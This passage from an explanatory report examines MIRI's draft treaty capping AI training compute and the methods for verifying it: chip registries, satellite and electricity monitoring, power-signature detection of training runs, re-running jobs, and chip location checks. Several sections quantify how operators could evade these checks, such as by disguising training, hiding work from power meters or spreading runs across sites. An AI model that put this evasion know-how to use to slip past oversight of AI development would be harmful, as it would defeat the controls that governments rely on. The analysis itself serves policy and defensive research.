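Dividing 10²² by that figure gives about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. Dividing 10²⁴ by it gives a hundred times as long, about five years. The same arithmetic for larger clusters shows how much the number of chips matters:

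| Total FLOP | What the draft does above this level | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Requires approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bans further training of existing models | 6 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Bans training altogether | 5 years | 29 days | 3 days |

A hobbyist with 16 chips could reach the monitoring threshold but would take an extremely long time to reach the ceiling. Reaching it sooner would require a cluster large enough that it would have to be registered and monitored by inspectors. A limit on clusters would not be enough by itself either. Registered data centres would hold nearly all the world's AI chips, and without a ceiling on FLOP their owners could use them to train a model of any size.

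Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to a cheat, namely that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does about twice as fast, and are busy half the time. The 16 chips then need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, about ten weeks to pass the post-training limit, and two years to reach 10²⁴. A determined group with a downloaded model could easily manage the ten weeks. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit may have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, which would double all these times.

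Someone could also try to combine several small clusters. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines are faster than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job. Ten groups of 16 chips training a single model would break the rules, though inspectors might have trouble finding them. If the groups could work together efficiently over the internet, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The draft therefore also bans research into training methods that spread the work over many sites.

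Governments would have 120 days to find all the clusters above the limit and bring them into registered sites. A large data centre could stay in place under the same owner. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely, much as cloud customers do now. The Technical Body would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could limit how many chips factories made each year.

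### What people could still do

Running existing models would remain legal, and companies could build specialised systems for tasks such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. But whenever the Technical Body decided that inspectors could not tell permitted work from forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think today's chips are too easy to tamper with for remote checks to be reliable, so inspectors would need continuous access to the sites at first. If there were too few inspectors, owners could temporarily have to shut down much of the AI use that the treaty allows.

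The research rules would affect fewer people but restrict them more. They are meant to stop better algorithms from undermining the ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training across many sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. The Technical Body would classify each line of research as "controlled", meaning governments monitor it, or "banned". Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

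Each government would have to track its own specialists and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which they think is few enough for governments to track a significant fraction. They also suggest incentives. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, an international centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills.

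Scher and colleagues hope that the restrictions will do negligible harm outside AI. That is hard to reconcile with the ban on better ways to manufacture AI chips, because some of the same processes also make smartphone chips. The Technical Body would have to either let those processes improve, which would also improve AI chips, or hold back progress in other electronics.

### From a complaint to an air strike

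A government that suspected a violation would first ask the accused country for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the government could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agreed, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council then found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

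The draft's last resort is a "Protective Action", which could be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or a military strike on a data centre. Except in an emergency, governments would have to try milder measures first, such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A government that attacked would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow another government. All members would promise in advance not to retaliate against an attack that followed these rules. The draft's precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. States could threaten such attacks without a treaty, but the draft argues that written rules would make the threat clearer and harder to abuse.

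The inspection procedure is weakest in China and the United States, where it matters most. A challenge inspection needs the consent of every Council member, so either country could veto one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, makes obstruction much harder because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. To compensate, the draft lets each of the two powers rely on its own spies and satellites, and lets any member take Protective Action on credible evidence without the Council's approval. But if one superpower blocked an inspection, the other would have to choose between living with its suspicions, applying economic pressure and attacking a nuclear-armed state.

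The agreement would have no expiry date. The proposal suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed on which methods worked, and an internationally monitored project was ready to proceed carefully. It says this could take decades. A country could leave earlier with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. The treaty would therefore spare only the GPUs of countries that stayed in it. The proposal acknowledges that the world failed to impose comparable conditions on North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

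### An earlier and simpler draft

Two years earlier, Andrea Miotti, then at the London AI company Conjecture, had proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The proposed treaty is a few pages long and could take effect once two states had ratified it. Governments would regulate developers who used more than 10²¹ FLOP, report their own large concentrations of chips and later negotiate about an agency to check the reports. They would review the ceiling at least once a year, expecting to lower it as algorithms improved. A country could leave with six months' notice.

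The 2023 draft is stricter in one respect, because it prohibits possessing and using any system above the ceiling as well as developing one. Read literally, this would have required OpenAI to switch off GPT-4. The MIRI treaty lets people keep existing models, so countries would give up much less by joining.

The later draft is stricter in most other respects because it closes gaps in the earlier one. Miotti set no limit on clusters, although a single H100 can pass 10²¹ FLOP in about a month and no inspector could realistically notice that. Miotti also defined a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Most developers train with 16-bit or shorter numbers, so a company could have argued that its operations did not count. Scher and colleagues count operations in every format. The 2023 draft also leaves research unrestricted and lowers the ceiling each year to keep up with it. This constrains scientists less,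 but inspectors must look for ever smaller clusters as the ceiling falls.

### Countries that refuse and members that cheat

Some governments would probably refuse to join. Scher and colleagues expect few holdouts if the United States and China are determined. Members would keep access to chips, while outsiders could buy neither chips nor the equipment to make them. Holdouts would also start from a weak position, since the United States and China have received more than four-fifths of the AI computing power installed since 2022. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a similar agreement, did not stop every holdout. It has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining. Scher and colleagues regard one superintelligence anywhere as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so they would consider even one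 such failure too many. They propose to stop holdouts by force, but the countries in their examples, Iraq and Iran, had no nuclear weapons. Threatening a data centre in Russia, which has them, would be far more dangerous.

A member might instead sign the treaty and hide some chips. Scher and colleagues think that investigators would easily find a site with 100,000 chips and would probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. A thousand hidden H100s could pass the ceiling in a month, but the resulting model would have used less computing power than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. The same cluster would need more than nine months for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and 79 years for one of 10²⁷. The low ceiling therefore gives the coalition a margin for error, unless the cheats have much better algorithms. A secret research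 project would be the hardest violation to detect. Scher and colleagues concede that a project pursuing a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

A government that broke the agreement openly could move much faster. If it expelled the inspectors and efficiently linked a million H100-equivalents, it could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about a month. OpenAI alone was using more chips than that at the end of 2025. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories instead, the same government might need a decade or more to build the hardware for such a run. This is an advantage of "burn all GPUs" over the treaty, at least if nobody can rebuild in secret. Scher and colleagues considered a ban on chips and decided against it because AI is useful and they believe verification can work. Their choice makes sense only if the coalition could agree on a response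 and carry it out within weeks.

### Power, lost benefits and free publication

The treaty would give governments powers they could abuse. Officials would know where every large cluster was, inspect training data and follow the careers of AI researchers. The paper proposing the treaty argues that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, it proposes dividing control among several countries, defining officials' powers narrowly and making their work transparent.

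This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but people who doubt that it is coming will compare the treaty with the freedoms they have now and see a large loss. The draft also divides control less than the reply implies. The United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. Researchers in India or Brazil would have to obey rules that neither they nor their governments could vote on.

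The size of the lost benefits is harder to judge. Everybody would give up whatever more capable general-purpose models could have done for medicine and the economy, the United States would lose its technological lead, and AI companies and their investors would lose money. The paper argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is far beyond what governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. That is a high figure for a profession to give about its own work, though most respondents put the chance lower. Even someone who put it at 2% could support a pause of a few years. A pause of several decades would be much harder to justify to that person, because most people alive today would miss the benefits.

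Critics who prefer a short pause suggest using AI systems to speed up alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first systems able to help would be both trustworthy and good enough to solve the problem quickly. They grant that even a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but want a treaty that allows a longer one in case alignment proves very difficult.

Waiting until models are obviously dangerous would preserve more of the benefits for now. But once people have a model that can do AI research or cause a catastrophe, limiting training is no longer enough. Governments must also control what people do with existing models, which would require much more intrusive surveillance. According to the paper proposing the treaty, the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence much by themselves. Models have become far more capable since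 then, so a government considering the treaty today would have to reassess this.

Another objection concerns the ban on publishing some research. The authors accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it necessary here because computing power and algorithms can substitute for each other, so a treaty that froze only one would fail as the other advanced. They also show that governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates freedom of speech.

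Until 1996 the United States also controlled encryption software as a munition. That precedent is discouraging because strong encryption spread around the world anyway. AI research resembles encryption more than bomb design, because private companies and universities already have the knowledge, and small experiments need no rare materials. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their precedents show such rules are politically possible, but not that they will work.

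### How near governments are

In 2025 the MIRI team wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Since then the two governments have begun formal talks about AI, but they have not limited it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Before the September meeting, Trump said he expected no new guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi was more receptive and urged safeguards at the White House, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

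At the September meeting, the governments nevertheless agreed to set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session due in November, and to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calls it an "AI" dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the White House's name does not mean that the Americans were negotiating about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

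*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the US and China. He also expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. Discussing these subjects is useful, but it doesn't require either country to do less AI training.

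Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI. A cap on training would be that kind of regulation. Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the leaders did not settle that dispute. They may meet a fourth time in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

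Scher and colleagues sketch a possible route to their treaty. First, the two countries would promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals, and would begin to track chips. Next, they would open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other each year about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after that. The incident channel belongs to the second step, but Washington and Beijing have not announced the promises, disclosures or advance notice that would accompany it, and neither has offered to register its chips or admit the other's inspectors. MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a surge of public concern suddenly creates it. If a crisis does occur, the incident channel may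 at least help each government learn of it from the other.

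## Monitoring chips and training runs

If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying. Each would have to find any AI chips the other had not declared and confirm that the declared chips were doing only permitted work. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calls these tasks completeness and correctness, terms from arms control. Both matter, because a country could pass every inspection of its declared sites while training a forbidden model elsewhere.

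### Sales records and factory output

A search for undeclared chips would probably begin with paperwork, because AI chips are expensive, few companies make them, and most of the buyers are large firms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

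Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual data centres covers only the largest ones and accounts for 15% of the chips. A government could locate much of the rest by demanding delivery records, but officials would then see who was buying how much from whom, which companies normally keep secret.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, counted fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three of them make nearly all the main processors. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip as it left and track it to a registered data centre. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set up a registry of chips and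 their owners in less than a year.

A registry of new chips would miss those already sold, but the stock grows so fast that their share of the total would soon shrink. If inspectors had started recording chips leaving the factory in January 2025, and nobody had diverted any in transit, the registry would have covered about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power by December.

### Satellite images and electricity meters

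The remaining chips could be anywhere, and how easily investigators could find them depends mainly on how many are in one place. An H100 draws about 700 watts. The rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, to 1.4 kilowatts, so

100,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 140 megawatts, and 1,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 1.4 megawatts.

A site that draws 140 megawatts needs its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment. Many hospitals, factories and university campuses use 1.4 megawatts. The average American home uses about 1.2 kilowatts.

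| H100s at one site | Power with cooling | Equivalent in American homes | Cooling equipment visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 117,000 | Large arrays of cooling towers or water chillers |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 | The same, on a building too small to need them otherwise |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 140 kW | 120 | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

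The last column, from Koopmanschap and Barten, shows why satellite images stop being useful somewhere below 10,000 chips. They cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in such images. It found every test site that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, but the result fits what is known about cooling equipment. A government can buy or take satellite images without anyone's permission, and they reveal little beyond the outside of a building.

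These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. The MIRI team was more optimistic and expected investigators to find a site with 10,000 chips. The difference matters because 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times the usual estimates for GPT-4, in less than ten months. Neither estimate includes what intelligence agencies can do in secret.

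Electricity companies can detect much smaller loads. Parshall studied clusters of 16 H100s, roughly the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep unregistered. With generous cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, far too much to pass for a household. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use at least that much on average, but most use it unevenly. A typical business closes at night, so its average load is about half its peak, while a training cluster runs around the clock. In a measured sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only 6 with an average load above 90% of their peak. If that sample were representative, inspectors would have about 3,700 such buildings to visit nationwide, though a national model of the building stock suggests fewer than ten.

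Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates from police seizures that a typical growing site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to 16 H100s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power flowing into each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and looked for thieves where the two differed. It eventually reduced the theft by more than 80%. But the growers were bypassing their meters. A data centre whose power is metered creates no discrepancy, so the utility would have to recognise it by its steady load.

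Meter data can also expose how people live and work. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued over it. A search for clusters could set a much higher threshold and leave out homes, which would avoid most of that problem.

A more serious limitation is that the utility has to be honest. Parshall's results apply to a government that is looking for chips inside its own borders and trusts its own meters. If American investigators suspected the Chinese government of hiding a data centre, or vice versa, they would be relying on records that the suspected government could alter.

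### Informants and spies

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and engineers, and any of them may talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, because they need no new technology and can reveal what satellites can't photograph, such as a secret research project. Governments that kept track of specialists, as MIRI's draft would require, might also notice if some disappeared into secret work.

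Relying on informants works best against large projects, since a small site employs few people and attracts little attention. It also exposes whatever the informant knows, including secrets unrelated to the agreement. Intelligence agencies may learn of a hidden site but refuse to tell other governments how they know, for fear of endangering the source. A challenge inspection would then be the obvious way to confirm the report in public.

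### Training spread over many sites

Most of these methods detect large clusters, on the assumption that a large training run needs one. That assumption is getting weaker because developers can now train one model on groups of chips in different places that exchange data much less often. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that governments cannot rely on cluster size alone, citing Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters, and Google's continuing research as evidence that the technique is improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds it unclear whether such training can keep up with the leading models, but warns that if it can, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

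Spreading the chips out has a disadvantage for the cheat, which is that inspectors need to find only one site to expose the whole project. Parshall used this to estimate how many visits it would take. Electricity records would not settle the matter for about 235,000 larger sites in the United States, so inspectors would have to visit some of those at random. If *k* of the *N* sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one is roughly

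1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ.

Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupied 130 of the 235,000 sites. Inspectors would have to make about 5,350 visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, or fewer than 2,700 a year over two years. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could easily organise this many.

Smaller runs would require many more visits. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about a tenth as many sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. With less favourable assumptions about where the chips might be, Parshall's estimates rise to 6,700 visits a year for the larger run and 40,000 for the smaller one. In every case, Parshall assumes that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

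MIRI's proposed ceiling is another ten times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Random visits would hardly help at that scale because there would be so few sites to find. Governments would have to track chips from the factory and rely on informants. The low ceiling would leave some margin for error, but that margin would shrink as algorithms improved.

### Counting the declared chips

Once a country has declared its chips, inspectors need to know which ones to watch. Scher and Thiergart would begin by excluding computers that could not contribute much to a large training run. They suggest using the definition of an AI chip in American export rules, which leaves out most ordinary processors and gaming cards. They would also like to exempt data centres with only a few AI chips, but this is risky because training can be spread across sites, and they think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

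For the rest, the owner would report the number, type and location of the chips, and inspectors would visit to look for a random sample. This needs no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart thought it could begin within a year. If 1% of the chips at a site were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of noticing. Small losses are much harder to detect. To have the same chance of noticing that 16 chips were missing from a site with 100,000, the inspector would have to look for about 17,000.

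Inspectors would therefore also want to install cameras and check everything that passes through the gates, to stop anyone from removing chips between visits. Under the START arms-reduction treaty, which took effect in 1994, American inspectors kept a similar permanent watch outside a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could arrange this for data centres in less than two years. Counting and cameras reveal how many chips a country has and where they are, which would be useful to an enemy in a war, though they need not reveal what the chips are computing.

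*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, 2025) borrows another practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that a nuclear plant matches the design its owner declared. The same check at a data centre would show whether the builders had added a hidden room for undeclared chips.

People who compare chip monitoring with nuclear inspections acknowledge several limits to the comparison. Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies own most AI chips. Almost everyone agrees that nuclear weapons are dangerous, but many people doubt that AI is, and the AI industry is enormously valuable. Scher and Thiergart add that a lost chip is hard to tell from other computer hardware at a distance. Inspectors looking for nuclear material can measure its radiation. A chip also looks the same whether it is running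 an existing model or training a forbidden one, so inspectors would need to do more than count chips.

### How much work inspectors must account for

Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" for data centres. The operator logs every job, inspectors check the log, and the operator then shows that the chips had too little time left for a forbidden training run.

At a large site, inspectors must account for nearly all the chip time to rule out a training run at the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a run takes about 694,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, while 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Inspectors must therefore account for more than 90% of that time. Over a year, the share rises to more than 99.2%, or more than 99.9% at a site with 100,000 chips. A higher ceiling would make this much easier. If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors at the smaller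 site could leave most of a year's chip time unchecked and still rule out a violation there.

The log itself reveals which jobs a company runs and when. To check it without seeing the company's code, inspectors would have to measure the chips' activity from outside.

### Telling training from other work

One way to monitor chips is to measure the network traffic between them. When developers train a model on many chips, the chips must keep sending one another updates to the model's internal numbers. For a model with 70 billion of these numbers, at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 140 gigabytes, far larger than a chatbot's written answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Over a link of one gigabit a second, a full set of updates would take almost 19 minutes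 to send, while conventional training exchanges updates about once a second.

Data centres could impose network limits with modest changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could confirm them by looking at the cables, without access to any code. But the limits would interfere with some permitted work, particularly services that handle images and video. The same progress that lets developers spread training over many sites could also make the limits less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes researchers who think the usefulness of network limits is "increasingly questionable", because large-scale training can now manage with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

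Inspectors could instead examine the chips' power use, and researchers built several prototypes in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips to measure temperature, memory use, power and similar quantities. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 different programs on nine models of GPU. Their software correctly separated training from everything else 98.2% of the time, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult of the programs they had disguised. Taking the readings does not slow the chip or directly reveal a model's contents. However, the operator controls the software that passes the readings on, so inspectors could trust them only if the chips were tamper-proof. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, are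 exploring timing and memory tests for cases where inspectors cannot trust the chip or the computer around it.

A sensor that belongs to the inspector avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training is recognisable by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's internal numbers. When they tried four ways of disguising training, the software still detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of them and 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule raised detection for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

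A probe this fast might reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the structure of AI models, and even their internal numbers. A government would hesitate to let a rival attach such a probe to its most important computers. Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked nearly as well when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so inspectors could perhaps use a slower, less intrusive probe.

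Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse approach on the same type of chip. Kimpson recorded the permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The software detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is an excellent result for one chip running a very small model, but if 10,000 chips each raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would have to deal with some 27,000 a day.

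The approach also depends on a good initial recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm stayed on for almost all of the chip's idle time, and any inspector would have noticed the mistake. Another fault made the system miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarm. Inspectors can catch some of these faults by running a training job and checking whether the alarm goes off, but Kimpson found at least one that this test would not reveal.

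A single power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software recognised undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a site that did no training would still produce about three false alarms over the 288 recordings in a day. Combining the evidence from a whole day reduced the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. The software still caught 87% of runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise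 tested. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93% more computing power to train an equally good model.

These numbers are promising, but they come from simulated power data because operators do not publish measurements from whole data centres. Some permitted work, including certain kinds of inference, has a pattern of power use similar to that of training. A site with permission for small training runs would also set off the alarm, and inspectors would need to know how large each run was.

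Power use is a poor guide to that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power draw as

*P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀,

where *F* is the number of operations a second, *r* is the energy each one uses, and *P*₀ is the power that goes on everything else. The inspector's meter shows only *P*. Since *r* varies with the kind of arithmetic and the settings of the chip, the same reading is consistent with very different amounts of work. From measurements on Nvidia A100s, they calculate that in the worst case an inspector could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than the kind the operator declared. In a practical test they managed to hide 41%. A power meter can therefore help inspectors to recognise what kind of work a data centre is doing,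 but cannot by itself tell them how much.

### Re-running part of a job

Inspectors could check the amount of computing more directly by repeating some of the work. The operator would hand over enough information to reproduce a declared job, and inspectors would run a small piece of it in a data centre that both sides trusted. If the result matched, the operator had probably run the job as declared. Repeating 1% of a month-long job on 10,000 chips would occupy 100 similar chips for a month. Inspectors could also use the trusted data centre to answer particular questions, such as what type of model the job had produced, with only the answers reported.

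A successful match shows that the declared job happened but doesn't rule out other work, so inspectors would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time. Re-running the job can help with this too, because inspectors can measure how much energy it should have used and compare that with the original meter reading. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, under the strictest conditions, the work an operator could hide falls from 116% of the chip's capacity to 5.9%.

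That is a great improvement, but 5.9% of a large data centre's capacity is still a lot of computing power. At full speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the A100 result applied to them, up to 1.9 × 10²⁵ of those operations could be hidden from the power record, which is 19 times MIRI's ceiling. This is an upper limit, and a real operator might be able to hide much less. But a power meter and re-running would not be enough to enforce MIRI's ceiling at a site of that size, and inspectors would also need network limits, cameras or people on site.

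The main obstacle to re-running is secrecy. To repeat a job, inspectors need its code and data and often the model itself. Scher and Thiergart compare this information, in a world where governments run the leading AI projects, to the location of nuclear weapons in its sensitivity. Neither government would let the other's computers handle it without very strong guarantees. Scher and Thiergart call building a data centre that both could trust "a tall order" and list it among the projects that governments would have to start early. They also found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

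They also argue that access can often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and claims that governments could start with methods they already use at banks and nuclear power plants. Inspectors would work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, read digital records, question employees and examine the hardware. The article says this would make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as an aeroplane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller.

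Resident inspectors could plausibly monitor a large declared site, where they could ask about any job that looked odd and have the chips switched off if the answer was unconvincing. They would not help find undeclared sites, and their presence would let foreign officials see much of what the more elaborate methods are meant to protect. Governments would have to accept that exposure to get an agreement this year, or wait for better technology while the number of chips kept growing.

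## Controls built into AI chips

Governments could rely less on resident inspectors if engineers built some of the checks into the chips. A chip could be designed to prove roughly where it is, to stop working unless its permission is renewed, or to block connections that would make it part of a large cluster. In the most ambitious design, a second processor sealed in with the chip would enforce any rules the parties agreed on. Companies already check the location of some chips, but the other controls are still mostly proposals.

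### Proving where a chip is

Location verification measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server in a known place, called a landmark. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key, a secret number that only that chip holds, and keeps a matching public key that can confirm the chip's signature. The landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets a maximum distance from the landmark because no signal can travel faster than light. The random number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

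Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is therefore no more than

300 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

from the server. A reply after one millisecond puts it within 150 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which cuts the distance to roughly 100 kilometres, and the time the chip spends signing reduces it further.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a landmark server but cannot make it arrive faster than light. If somebody moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its replies to a landmark server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 over fibre. A server that accepted only replies within 5 milliseconds would reject them, but it would also reject slow replies from a chip in Singapore with a bad connection. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate but does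 not prove that anyone has moved the chip.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to detect that a chip has left Singapore for China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. It may not even show which country a chip is in, since the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles from central Singapore. The check also cannot show who is using a chip or what for, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting one that never leaves Malaysia.

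For a treaty, location checks would be most useful between inspections. An inspector who looks for a random sample of chips can easily miss a small loss. If every chip had to respond to a landmark each day, the loss of even 16 chips from a site with 100,000 would show up as missing replies, unless the owner had learned to forge them.

Existing hardware can do this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, points to working prototypes on Nvidia H100s. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also cites a demonstration on H100s. Alphabet reportedly tracks its own Tensor chips in a similar way to protect them from theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). However, Alphabet owns the chips it tracks, so unlike a smuggler, it has no reason to deceive the system.

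### Permission that expires

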